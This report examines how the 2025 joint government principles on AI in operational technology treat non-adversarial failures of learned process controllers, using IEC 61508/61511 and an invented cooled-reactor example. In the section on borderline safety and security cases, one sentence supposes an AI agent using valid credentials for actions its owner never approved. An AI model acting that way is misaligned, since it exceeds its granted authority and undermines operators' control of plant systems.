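# Cybersecurity and functional safety in government guidance on AI in industrial control

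## How a plant is controlled and protected, and where learned controllers enter

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or drive physical equipment, such as refinery controllers and water utility pumps. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, most of them responsible for cybersecurity, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (the joint principles) for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote it with the other seven.

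A learned controller, meaning a controller or optimiser whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of rules written by an engineer, can cause harm in a plant even when nobody attacks it. Operators may run it in conditions that its training data did not cover, the plant may change until the model's predictions no longer fit, or the controller may pick a target temperature that the equipment cannot hold. Process engineers have dealt with comparable failures of ordinary controllers for decades in a discipline called functional safety, which is covered by the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. Whether the agencies give enough weight to harm without an attacker depends a good deal on the protections a plant already has to keep a bad control decision from causing an accident.

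### From normal running to the relief valve

The basic unit of control is the loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature in a vessel, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command for an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

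Operators and engineers enter setpoints from a screen, but a setpoint can also come from another loop. For example, a temperature loop may set the target flow for a second loop, which moves the cooling valve. New software can steer the plant in the same way, by writing a setpoint, without any change to the loop that receives it.

A plant's control loops, with their screens and start-up sequences, make up the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant. *Control systems*, a technical guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes normal operating limits from safe operating limits. The BPCS works within the normal limits during start-up, steady running, shutdown and disturbance. The rest of the equipment is there to act in the margin between the normal and safe limits, before the process reaches the safe limits.

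When a temperature or pressure leaves its normal range, the first response is an alarm that calls the operator. Engineers should set the alarm far enough from danger that the operator has time to assess the situation and act. HSE does not normally class alarms as safety-related, but a timely response prevents a demand on the next system, meaning an occasion when the process needs a safety function to act.

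If the operator does not succeed, the safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over, using separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Each action against a specific hazardous event, such as closing a feed valve when a reactor overheats, is a safety function. HSE divides the equipment into trips and interlocks. A trip acts when the process has already crossed a limit, and it should not reset itself without good justification. An interlock blocks any action by an operator or the control system that might start a hazard, and it releases once the condition has passed. This protection must be sufficiently independent of the BPCS, because a shared sensor, power supply or maintenance error could disable both at once.

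Relief devices are the last of a vessel's own defences. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a primer from the vendor ABB, places relief valves and rupture disks (membranes that burst at a set pressure) among the measures that mitigate an event, after the operator actions and automatic shutdowns meant to prevent it. Relief devices need no software, but they must be the right size. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents, describes a case in which an operator, apparently by mistake, loaded a resin reactor with about 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient when the recipe required 20. The reaction ran away, the safety valve's capacity was insufficient, and the vessel burst. The accident killed three people and injured eleven.

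Engineers usually draw these defences as rings around the process. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (Honeywell, 2017) reproduces the version from IEC 61511, which runs from process design through basic control, alarms and operators, the SIS and mechanical protection to emergency response, first by the plant and then by the surrounding community. Strictly, a ring counts as a protection layer only if it can stop the accident sequence by itself, whatever has failed before it.

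### The two standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998 and replaced that edition in 2010. It is meant to serve as the basis for standards in particular industries and to guide engineers directly where no such standard exists (IEC, 2010). For each hazardous event the equipment could cause, engineers estimate the likelihood and severity, work out how much the risk must fall to become tolerable, and assign that reduction to safety functions. Each function receives a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands for how reliably it must work when needed. The SIL governs how engineers design, test, maintain and modify the system throughout its life.

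The 2010 edition is still in force. According to the IEC (2026) catalogue entry, voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. The new scope includes clarifications on human factors, security and AI, which it treats as a class of software technology. IEC limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. The two clauses it cites for those requirements concern human factors and security, and it cites none for AI.

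IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in the process industry, which includes chemical plants, refineries and gas processing. One IEC subcommittee maintains both the IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 series. The current Part 1 of IEC 61511, which contains the requirements, dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. IEC (2026) sells it with two guidance parts and two technical reports. Roughly, manufacturers of safety controllers work to IEC 61508, while the people who design and run the plant work to IEC 61511. For them, a new controller in the BPCS is a safety matter even if it never interacts with the SIS. HSE expects designers to have considered how ordinary control fails, and how often, where its failure can make demands on the safety system more frequent.

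### Making a learned controller

An engineer writes the rule for a conventional controller, for example to open the cooling valve in proportion to the temperature error. Developers of a learned controller obtain the rule in one of two main ways.

One way to build a learned controller is to train a model on plant records. Most large plants keep a historian, a database of sensor readings and control moves that may go back years. Developers use it to fit a model that predicts how the process will respond to a given move in a given state. Software then searches for the move with the best predicted result, such as the least steam for the same output. In a simpler variant, developers train the model to copy what good operators did. The records contain only conditions the plant has been through, and a well-run plant spends little time near its limits.

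The other way is reinforcement learning, usually on a simulator. A program called the agent tries a control move on the simulated plant and receives a score for what follows. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the mapping from process state to move, to raise the total score. The main attraction is that the agent can overheat a simulated reactor a thousand times without doing any damage. But the agent learns the simulator's behaviour, so any difference between the simulator and the plant affects the policy.

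Both routes are awkward for functional safety, for a reason set out in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards published unaltered as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When safety functions were all hardware, engineers worried mostly about random breakdowns. Software shifted their attention to systematic failures, which people introduce through specification, design, operation or change, and which recur until someone removes the cause. The mature practices for avoiding these failures consist largely of checking a program against its specification. Machine-learned functions depend less on a specification and more on data, so there is less to check them against.

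### Four ways to connect it

Once it exists, a learned controller can reach the process in four ways.

- **Advice to an operator.** The model recommends a move on a screen, and a person decides whether to make it.
- **Setpoints for an existing loop.** The model writes a target, and the conventional loop moves the valve to reach it. Engineers can limit the range of targets that the loop will accept.
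- **Direct command of a valve or other actuator.** The model takes the place of the loop's own algorithm and sends a new command every cycle.
- **Part of a safety function.** The model helps to decide whether the plant should shut down, or supplies a measurement on which that decision rests.

In the first three, the alarms, the SIS and the relief devices stay as they were, and a mistake by the model is in principle one more disturbance for them to handle. The fourth puts the model inside the protection. The technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards draws a similar distinction with its "usage levels". Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, and Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate. Level D requires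 enough segregation and control of behaviour that the AI has no effect on the safety function. A model that moves setpoints or valves belongs in Level C on any natural reading, because where it holds the process determines how often the process approaches a trip, and its owner would need a strong argument to claim Level D.

Direct control by a learned controller is already in commercial use. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several of its reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Acid gas removal strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, typically with an amine solution that steam then regenerates. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to its existing production control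 system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. The agents took over in three phases. Initially, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and there was far less manual intervention. These are the supplier's figures, from an evaluation that was still running. The announcement gives no information on trips, alarms or occasions when operators switched the agents off, and does not specify which valves or setpoints the agents command.

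Evidence on the other connections is weaker. CISA and ASD's ACSC list AI uses in a table arranged by the Purdue Model, a standard map of plant computing that runs from field devices at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and 5. Recommendations to operators appear at Level 3, the site-wide supervisory level. The table covers "established and potential" uses without marking which are which, so it shows that the agencies recognise advice to operators as a use, but not how many plants have adopted it. It has no entry for a model that writes setpoints.

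Guidance on AI in safety functions is unclear. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that AI "such as LLMs" (large language models, which generate text) almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. But their table mentions small pre-trained models at Level 1, among local controllers, for "maintaining a known safe state", which is very close to what a safety function does. The agencies may have meant ordinary control. Neither the agencies nor Yokogawa names a plant where a learned model is part of a SIS.

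### A cooled reactor

A vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat is a good test case. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that the reaction rate, and with it the heat release, doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Heat removal increases only linearly with temperature. Thermal runaway begins when heat is released faster than it is removed, because the surplus warms the mixture, which then releases heat even faster.

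The following reactor is invented, and its numbers are deliberately simple.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Usual reactor temperature | 160 °C |
| Heat release at 160 °C | 1,250 kW, doubling with every 10 °C |
| Maximum cooling | 10 kW for each degree between reactor and coolant |
| Usual coolant temperature | 20 °C |
| Setpoints that the learned controller may choose | 150 to 165 °C |
| Alarm | 168 °C |
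| Independent trip | 175 °C |

The learned controller has the second kind of connection. It chooses the temperature setpoint, and a conventional loop adjusts the coolant to hold that temperature. The reaction runs faster when hotter, so a production target can push an optimiser toward the upper part of the setpoint range.

Two formulas describe the heat balance at a reactor temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

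heat release = 1,250 × 2^((*T* − 160)/10) kW

maximum removal = 10 × (*T* − coolant temperature) kW

At 160 °C the reaction releases 1,250 kW of heat. The reactor is 140 °C hotter than the coolant, so the cooling system can remove up to 1,400 kW. The loop needs 1,250 kW to hold the temperature steady, about 89% of that capacity, leaving 150 kW in reserve.

Suppose a small disturbance warms the reactor to 161 °C. Heat release rises to about 1,340 kW and cooling capacity to 1,410 kW. The loop opens the coolant valve fully, the cooling removes about 70 kW more than the reaction releases, and the temperature falls back to 160 °C. As long as cooling capacity exceeds heat release, the loop can reverse a temperature rise without the alarm or the trip.

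## What "safety" and "security" mean in the guidance and in the standards

When the cooled reactor warms to 161 °C and its control loop brings it back to 160 °C, the loop has kept the plant safe in the everyday sense. An engineer trained on IEC 61508 would call this ordinary control, because no safety function has acted. The joint principles use the term "functional safety" much more loosely, and the difference affects which of a learned controller's mistakes readers will think the guidance covers.

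### Safety in IEC 61508

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines these terms, and the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats the main definitions. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe plant can still have some chance of an accident. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property, the environment or people's health. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", so the reacting mixture in the vessel is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong.

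Functional safety is the part of overall safety "that depends on the correct functioning of" safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures, which on the reactor are the trip and the relief valve. The learned controller belongs to the control system, and those safeguards are there to catch the control system's errors. If the controller outputs a bad setpoint, the plant becomes less safe, but functional safety in the strict sense fails only if the trip does not work when it is needed.

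Functional-safety engineers consider ordinary control mainly to estimate how often a safety system will have to intervene. Strictly speaking, others are responsible for how well the controller runs the plant.

The standard defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", so replacing a faulty controller with an identical one does not fix the failure.

### Safety and security in the joint principles

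CISA and ASD's ACSC define safety in an OT environment as "physical safety (formally, functional safety)", and state that "safety" on its own always means functional safety. They are concerned with physical systems that can hurt people or damage property, such as dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control. In an appendix they also adopt NIST's broad definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. This covers a reactor that overheats because an optimiser set its targets too high.

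The same appendix cites IEC 61508 for functional safety, but gets it slightly wrong. The agencies write of safety-related systems that "the safety of these systems depends on them operating correctly". In the IEC definition, the safety of the plant depends on them. The agencies reference a set of IEC slides from 2022, not the standard itself.

The agencies reasonably wanted to keep physical harm separate from the other things people call AI safety, such as bias and harmful content, which they leave to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. But equating physical safety with functional safety makes at least one of their recommendations ambiguous, which is to design "functional safety procedures that account for the AI system". A process-safety engineer could reasonably take this to be about the SIS, and leave a setpoint optimiser that never touches the SIS to the control department. A security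 manager could just as reasonably take it to cover every way in which AI might injure someone, and assume that the functional-safety staff are handling it.

The agencies define security as ensuring properties such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Their fuller definition, taken from NIST, is protection against *unauthorized* access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A vessel can therefore overheat without any breach of security in this sense. For example, a learned controller with valid credentials might write a setpoint within its permitted range that the cooling cannot maintain. The data are intact, every system is available, and every action is authorised.

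### Hazards, adversaries and frequencies

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), a paper on how to combine safety and security, describes safety as the desire to protect people from harm and security as the desire to protect a system's assets. The two disciplines' methods differ as much as their aims.

A safety engineer starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, asking how often each occurs and what stands in its way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reactor's coolant pump fails once in ten years and that the trip fails on one demand in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, the frequency of an unprotected overheating from this cause is

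0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. Maintenance records for pumps and regular tests of the trip can support both numbers.

Security engineers start with the threat, a person who has a reason to attack the system. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a countermeasure is anything that reduces a threat or a vulnerability. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as IEC TR 63069, gives advice on using IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443, the standards on the security of industrial control systems. It formally defines an attack as a deliberate attempt, deriving from "an intelligent threat", to evade security services and violate the system's security policy.

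The calculation above no longer holds when such a person is involved. Someone who wants to overheat the reactor would disable the trip first and then stop the pump, so the first figure no longer describes a rate of breakdown and the two events are no longer independent. There is also no good way to estimate a new figure. Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, gives several reasons: nobody knows all the vulnerabilities, the skill of determined attackers varies, and new flaws and methods appear after the assessment is finished. He adds that an engineer who cannot establish a failure probability for a component would, by the usual logic of fault trees, have to set it to 1 and rely on something else.

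A learned controller is an odd case because it has neither an adversary nor a dependable failure rate. Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate from many similar pumps, but no such population exists for a model trained on one plant's records. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a white paper by a panel of experts for the British national standards body, warns against modelling digital technology from historical component failures, since it does not generally fail that way. Functional safety does cover systematic failures, which engineers control through rigorous development and testing without assigning them a rate. It also helps that no attacker is trying to make the controller fail at the worst moment for the plant. But a controller rewarded for running hot does not fail at random, and it will return to the same bad setpoint whenever the same conditions recur.

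### Failure without a fault

Even the category of systematic failure does not fit some errors of a learned controller well. Suppose that the developers trained the model properly on good records, the code has no bugs, and the sensors and hardware are working. On an unusual day, the model predicts that the cooling will cope with a certain setpoint, but it does not. It is unclear what failed in that case.

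The answer depends on what the developers specified. If they required the controller to keep the reactor below its alarm limit in all conditions, its training caused it to miss that requirement, and the failure is systematic. If they asked only for the cheapest setpoint between 150 and 165 °C, it did what they specified. The second case is probably common, because data replace much of the specification in machine learning.

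ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its subject includes performance limitation, where a function is not good enough for the situation although no part of it is broken. A typical example is a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in fog. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions ISO 21448 in a short note and as one of the few standards with AI-related content, but chemical plants are not obliged to apply ISO 21448.

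Performance limitation matters for the comparison with security because it leaves little to detect. A security team that checks the model file against the approved version will find no difference, and a maintenance team will find no defective part. "Non-adversarial failure", a failure that leads to harm with no attacker involved, is a useful general term that covers this case as well as broken hardware and faulty design.

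### Cases near the border

The distinction between attack and accident is clear enough in the definitions, but some cases are hard to sort.

Bad training data can come from an attack or a mistake. If an intruder alters six months of a reactor's records so that the temperatures are too low, this is data poisoning. If a technician miscalibrates the sensor and produces the same records, it is an ordinary mistake, but the resulting model may be the same. CISA and ASD's ACSC group the two as "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", under the heading of data privacy and security. However, access control stops only the intruder, because the technician was authorized to work on the sensor. Comparing the records with a second measurement can expose either problem, although a capable intruder might alter both sets of records. Grouping the two does no harm if it prompts someone to make that comparison,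 but it does if the plant concludes that access control has dealt with bad data in general.

A live sensor raises the same difficulty and leaves less time to think. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 5 °C low, the control loop holds the reactor at 165 °C while the screen shows 160 °C. An alarm on the same sensor, set at 168 °C, sounds when the true temperature is 173 °C, which leaves the operator 2 °C before the trip instead of 7 °C. The effect is the same whether the sensor is miscalibrated or an attacker is feeding it false values. BSI notes that faults and attacks may show the same symptoms and that the response cannot wait for a diagnosis, so it advises teams to investigate fault, failure and malicious action in parallel. The independent trip has its own sensor and still acts at 175 °C, unless an attacker has compromised the trip as well.

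Some events involve both safety and security. BSI gives the example of a technician who plugs in a wireless dongle to update a device, gets called away and forgets it. Leaving it there is an honest mistake that gives an attacker a way in.

An AI agent might also use valid credentials for something its owner never approved, with no attacker behind it. IEC's definition of an "inside attack" covers unapproved use of authorised access, but an attack must also be deliberate, and it is unclear whether "deliberate" applies to software.

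### Where the controls agree and where they collide

Many security measures also help against accidents. Segmentation divides a network so that traffic crosses only at controlled points, which slows an intruder and limits what a faulty model can reach. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives this kind of isolation, such as a software sandbox, as an example of the segregation that usage Level D requires. Access control keeps out unauthorised users and can also stop an authorised engineer from changing the wrong limit. BSI judges that failures result more often from honest mistakes or lack of knowledge than from deliberate acts, and that effective security controls could prevent some of them.

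Logging has a similar double use. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. The logs are meant for compliance and forensic analysis, but a process engineer could also use them to find out which setpoints came before a trip.

The most serious conflict between safety and security is probably over changes to the system. Engineers validate a safety system in a particular configuration, and their assurance holds only for that configuration. Security staff need to patch software whenever someone discovers a new vulnerability. Hunter gives the example of a railway interlock, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. If the railway delays a patch to keep the interlock stable, a published vulnerability stays open. If it patches the security software, the new version may mistake legitimate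 activity for an attack and block the safety function. The BSI panel thinks that one apparent solution, freezing the safety system and surrounding it with security measures that adapt, "cannot be effectively realized".

Retraining a learned controller, like installing an unvalidated patch, can make it behave differently from the version engineers tested. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification for this reason.

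Encryption adds delay because the sender has to encrypt each message and the receiver has to decrypt it. The delay can matter in a loop that repeats every few milliseconds, but it hardly matters in a reactor temperature loop, which can usually tolerate a second of it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend encryption and separately warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, but they leave operators to work out how encryption affects timing.

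Locking people out is more dangerous. Refusing a doubtful login is the cautious choice for security, but in an emergency it is safer to let the operator act. Hunter notes that an expired certificate or password could block access to the interlock's emergency operation. Emergency keys and passwords solve that problem, but attackers could steal them. Making systems easier to observe involves a similar but smaller trade-off. BSI recommends it but concedes that the test points could introduce vulnerabilities.

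These conflicts don't justify doing without security. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) is one of several papers that propose analysing the trade-offs explicitly, and it notes that safety and security measures can also overlap so much that one becomes unnecessary. But a plant that takes its AI advice mainly from security specialists needs someone to check how each measure affects the process.

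### Combining the two in practice

IEC 61511 already makes some of this combination compulsory for plants that follow it. Since 2016, clause 8.2.4 of Part 1 has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS). The plant must identify the devices concerned, the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, the likelihood and consequences of those threats, and any further risk reduction needed. The threats include human error as well as deliberate attacks. The designers must then make the SIS resilient against the risks identified.

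In that assessment, a learned controller with a network connection to the SIS would count as a possible route for an intruder. The safety of its setpoints is covered by the hazard and risk analysis that the same part of the standard requires. A plant needs both, and a good result in one is not evidence of a good result in the other.

The standards were slow to address safety and security together. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) criticised the functional safety standards of the time for not considering security threats, and security standards for not treating safety with the same rigour. In its case study, based on the machinery standard IEC 62061, an analysis that included security threats found hazards that the traditional method would have missed. IEC maintains that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already took into account that security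 can affect functional safety. Both claims can be true if IEC 61508 mentioned the problem but left the method for handling it to other documents.

IEC TR 63069, an attempt to supply a framework, assigns work under IEC 61508 to a "safety domain" and work under IEC 62443 to a "security domain". Security specialists establish a "security environment", in which all relevant countermeasures are "in place and effective", and safety engineers assume it holds when they evaluate the safety functions. Hunter describes two further principles, that safety measures should not open a way around security and that security measures should not impair safety functions.

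According to *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, another message to the system-safety list, about 60 terms have more than one definition across the two series, and for about half of them the definitions differ moderately or significantly. IEC also had to add a note to the definition of a countermeasure, explaining that "minimizing the harm" there does not relate to functional safety.

The assumption of an effective security environment drew the strongest criticism. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objected that the definition does not help anyone build such an environment or prove that they have one. Before the report was published, Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, complained that the drafters had ignored harmful interactions between countermeasures and safety. The published text partly addresses this subject in a subclause on trade-off analysis. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069,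 Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, still called the security environment concept "overly-strong".

Hunter, who belonged to the working group but wrote for himself, conceded that the wording could have been better but defended the idea. He argued that nobody can demonstrate the effectiveness of cybersecurity with the certainty engineers expect of a safety function, so at some point the security specialists have to state that they have minimised the risk and let the safety work proceed. That seems right as a description of how projects get finished. The critics are also right that such an assumption needs checking for as long as the plant runs, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing.

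The IEC framework is useful for learned controllers because it shows who is responsible for a bad setpoint. Even inside a perfect security environment, the model can output a temperature setpoint that the cooling cannot hold, and the safety engineers have to identify that hazard in their own analysis. The joint principles do not divide responsibility this way, and BSI describes the likely result, which is that each discipline may overlook a danger or assume it is the other's responsibility.

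## What the agencies' guidance says about failures without an attacker

A plant owner who wants official advice on putting AI into a control system will probably start with the joint principles, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Their usefulness for failures without an attacker depends on how many of the risks they cover can occur without an attack, how specific the advice on each risk is, and which documents the agencies recommend for more detail.

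### Authors, contributors and status

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None of the nine regulates process safety. The National Cyber Security Centre signed for the United Kingdom, but HSE, which inspects chemical plants, did not sign.

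CISA and its partners thank BP, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, Nozomi Networks, which monitors industrial networks for intrusions, and some unnamed Australian critical infrastructure organisations for contributing. BP runs refineries, so people with process-safety experience may well have commented on drafts, but the agencies do not explain who contributed what. None of the named companies makes safety controllers.

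The agencies group their advice under four principles. Owners should understand AI, including its risks, how to develop it securely and what training their staff need. They should consider whether AI suits the plant, given the business case, the data, the vendor and the existing equipment. They should set up governance, with clear roles, testing and attention to regulation. They should also build in oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies state in a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligation, so a plant's duties under process-safety law do not change.

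NSA (2025) condensed the advice into six measures when it announced the text. Only one, pushing data out of the OT network to a separate AI system, is mainly a security measure. The others, such as adopting AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks and keeping a human in critical decisions, would help against a badly trained model as much as against an intruder. Pushing data out also has a safety benefit, because a model that only receives copies of plant data cannot change a setpoint. It therefore does not suit a learned controller, which has to send commands to the plant.

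### Which risks need an attacker

The agencies list ten risks, with the likely effects of each on OT and the parts of the guidance that deal with it, and note that the list is not exhaustive. Nine of the risks can affect a plant that has never been attacked. The tenth, cybersecurity risk, depends on an attacker who manipulates the model, its data or its software to produce wrong results or get past a safeguard. The last column below gives the most specific advice in the joint principles on each risk.

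| Risk | Needs an attacker? | Most specific help |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Named methods, including a catalogue of attacks on AI, red teaming and software inventories |
| Data quality | No | General advice to have experts curate the data |
| Model drift | No | A statistical method, shown on maintenance forecasts |
| Lack of explainability | No | General advice to prefer models that people can interpret |
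| Operator cognitive load | No | A measure of false alarms, with no target |
| Regulatory compliance | No | Logging, and three security documents |
| Dependency on AI | No | A check of AI output against other sensors |
| Interoperability | No | Staged tests, with no pass mark |
| Complexity | No | General advice to consider established technology first |
| Reliability | No | A warning against LLMs for safety decisions; staged tests and fallback thresholds, with no values |

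However, the figure of nine out of ten overstates how much of the guidance is about bad control decisions. Regulatory compliance is a burden on the owner rather than a way for a plant to fail. Complexity and poor explainability make other failures more likely or harder to repair. Cognitive load and dependency concern the people in the control room, and the effects listed under interoperability are maintenance costs and trouble with recovery. Data quality, drift and reliability are the only risks in which the model itself gives a wrong answer, which could send a bad setpoint to the cooled reactor.

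The data quality entry also mixes the two kinds of danger. CISA and ASD's ACSC begin with the difficulty of collecting good sensor data from equipment spread over a wide area. They then warn that a central store of such data would help an intruder plan a more precise attack. Keeping the data secret solves only the second problem.

The agencies clearly know that AI can endanger a plant without an attacker. One of the two examples of significant risk in their introduction is a process model that drifts over time. They list a safety effect for eight of the ten risks, all except interoperability and dependency on AI. The second omission is strange, because a shift team that can no longer run its reactor manually is surely a safety problem. The agencies warn that operators may miss critical safety information and lose the skill of running equipment by hand, but the only effects they list are dependence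 on technology and more complicated troubleshooting.

### How specific the advice is

Advice on a failure is most useful when it includes a method for finding or preventing it, a number to design to, or a test that a system can fail. The agencies offer little of this on any of the ten risks, including cybersecurity, and they give no safety limit or test with a pass mark for any of them. But they do name established methods for cybersecurity. Security teams can compare their defences with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. They can also ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and have specialists attack the AI system to find its weak points.

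For the other nine risks, some of the agencies' best advice is to train staff to check an AI output against another source, such as a temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. A shift team could start doing this immediately. For example, an operator of the cooled reactor who doubted the model's estimate of the reaction rate could compare it with how much the coolant warms as it passes through.

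CISA and its partners also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This extends the security practice of disclosing vulnerabilities to models that make errors without being attacked. If a vendor found that its optimiser chose too high a temperature at one plant, it could warn its other customers before the same conditions arose at their plants.

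Several of the cross-references are less helpful. For data quality, the agencies refer readers to a section on data security, which mostly covers who holds the data, which foreign laws might apply to them and how to keep them confidential. In the item on quality, the agencies recommend having people who know the process curate the data. They acknowledge that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture but do not explain how to capture them.

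The reliability entry covers AI making poor decisions. One of its six cross-references leads to a section on existing security and cybersecurity frameworks, which describes vulnerability audits, encryption, access logs and catalogues of attack techniques. None of these would reveal that a model recommends the wrong temperature. One of the two cross-references in the complexity entry leads to a list of integration challenges, which treats complexity as a problem because it creates new openings for an attacker.

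The joint principles have no matching section on fitting AI into existing safety frameworks. The nearest equivalent is a passage under the fourth principle, where the agencies write that adding AI to an OT network "inevitably generates new failure states" and that operators should work these into their functional safety and incident response processes, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. This is probably the most useful instruction in the document for a process-safety engineer, but the agencies do not explain how to find the failure states.

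The process industry usually looks for these failures with a hazard study. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would follow if a flow, temperature or pressure were too high, too low or missing altogether. For the cooled reactor, the team would also ask what happens if the learned controller freezes on its last setpoint, sends nothing, or sends a setpoint of 165 °C on a day when the coolant is unusually warm. The agencies do not mention hazard studies.

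The agencies do not name process-safety staff among the people who should govern AI. They want commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer, and participation from cybersecurity teams and experts in OT, IT and AI. A plant could sensibly count its process-safety engineers among the OT experts, but it could overlook them more easily than the cybersecurity teams, which the agencies list separately.

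#### Testing

The guidance has a section on testing, which sets out a sensible order of work. Operators begin with quick, simple tests on test equipment, then move on to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, where real control equipment runs against a simulated process. They put the AI system into production for further tests only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. The guidance leaves operators to decide what is sufficient. For the cooled reactor, a pass mark might be that no simulated run reaches the 168 °C alarm over a stated range of coolant temperatures and feed rates.

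The agencies also advise operators to test AI systems for safety impacts such as latency and interoperability, meaning whether the system responds in time and works with the rest of the equipment. A learned controller could do well on both and still choose a setpoint that the cooling cannot hold. The agencies note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when testers don't need to model physical effects. This does not help with the reactor, where the main question is whether the cooling can remove the heat.

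#### The generator example

Nearly all the figures in the joint principles come from one fictional example, an AI system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC set a goal of 30 days' warning. They define success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only figure under safety and security requirements is a cap on data traffic at 80% of network bandwidth. The agencies say false alarms should be "rare" but give no rate.

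The only risk in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early, which costs money. The example leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the model misses a failing generator and the machine breaks down in service, even though that mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

Elsewhere the agencies do want operators to know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the true ones. Suppose that a model monitors 1,000 machines, of which 10 will fail within the month. It flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 50. The maintenance team gets about 59 warnings, of which only 9 are real. After a few months of this, the team will probably take the warnings less seriously.

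The vendor could make the model stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 1% of the healthy machines, about 10. Suppose it then catches 6 of the 10 failures. Now 6 of 16 warnings are real, which would try the team's patience much less, but 4 machines fail without warning instead of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens when a machine fails, which is the first thing engineers who work to IEC 61508 consider. The agencies ask operators to know the error rates but give no way to decide which rates are acceptable.

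The agencies' other worked example, on monitoring, also involves a maintenance model, this one with read-only access to plant data. The example applies the statistical method for drift to forecasts of equipment downtime. Neither example contains a model that can move a valve or change a setpoint. This limits their usefulness to anyone installing a learned controller, because people usually have time to notice a bad maintenance forecast.

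### Where the agencies send readers

General advice is normal in a short text that nine agencies had to agree on. Readers who know where to look can find the detail elsewhere, so the text's references matter almost as much as its advice.

For technical standards on AI, CISA and its partners recommend three documents from the Securing Artificial Intelligence committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI TR 104 128 is a guide to cybersecurity for AI models and systems, ETSI TS 104 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for them, and ETSI TR 104 048 covers data supply chain security. Thirteen of the sixteen entries in the agencies' closing list of resources concern cybersecurity. The other three are CISA's general web page on AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the section of US law that defines AI.

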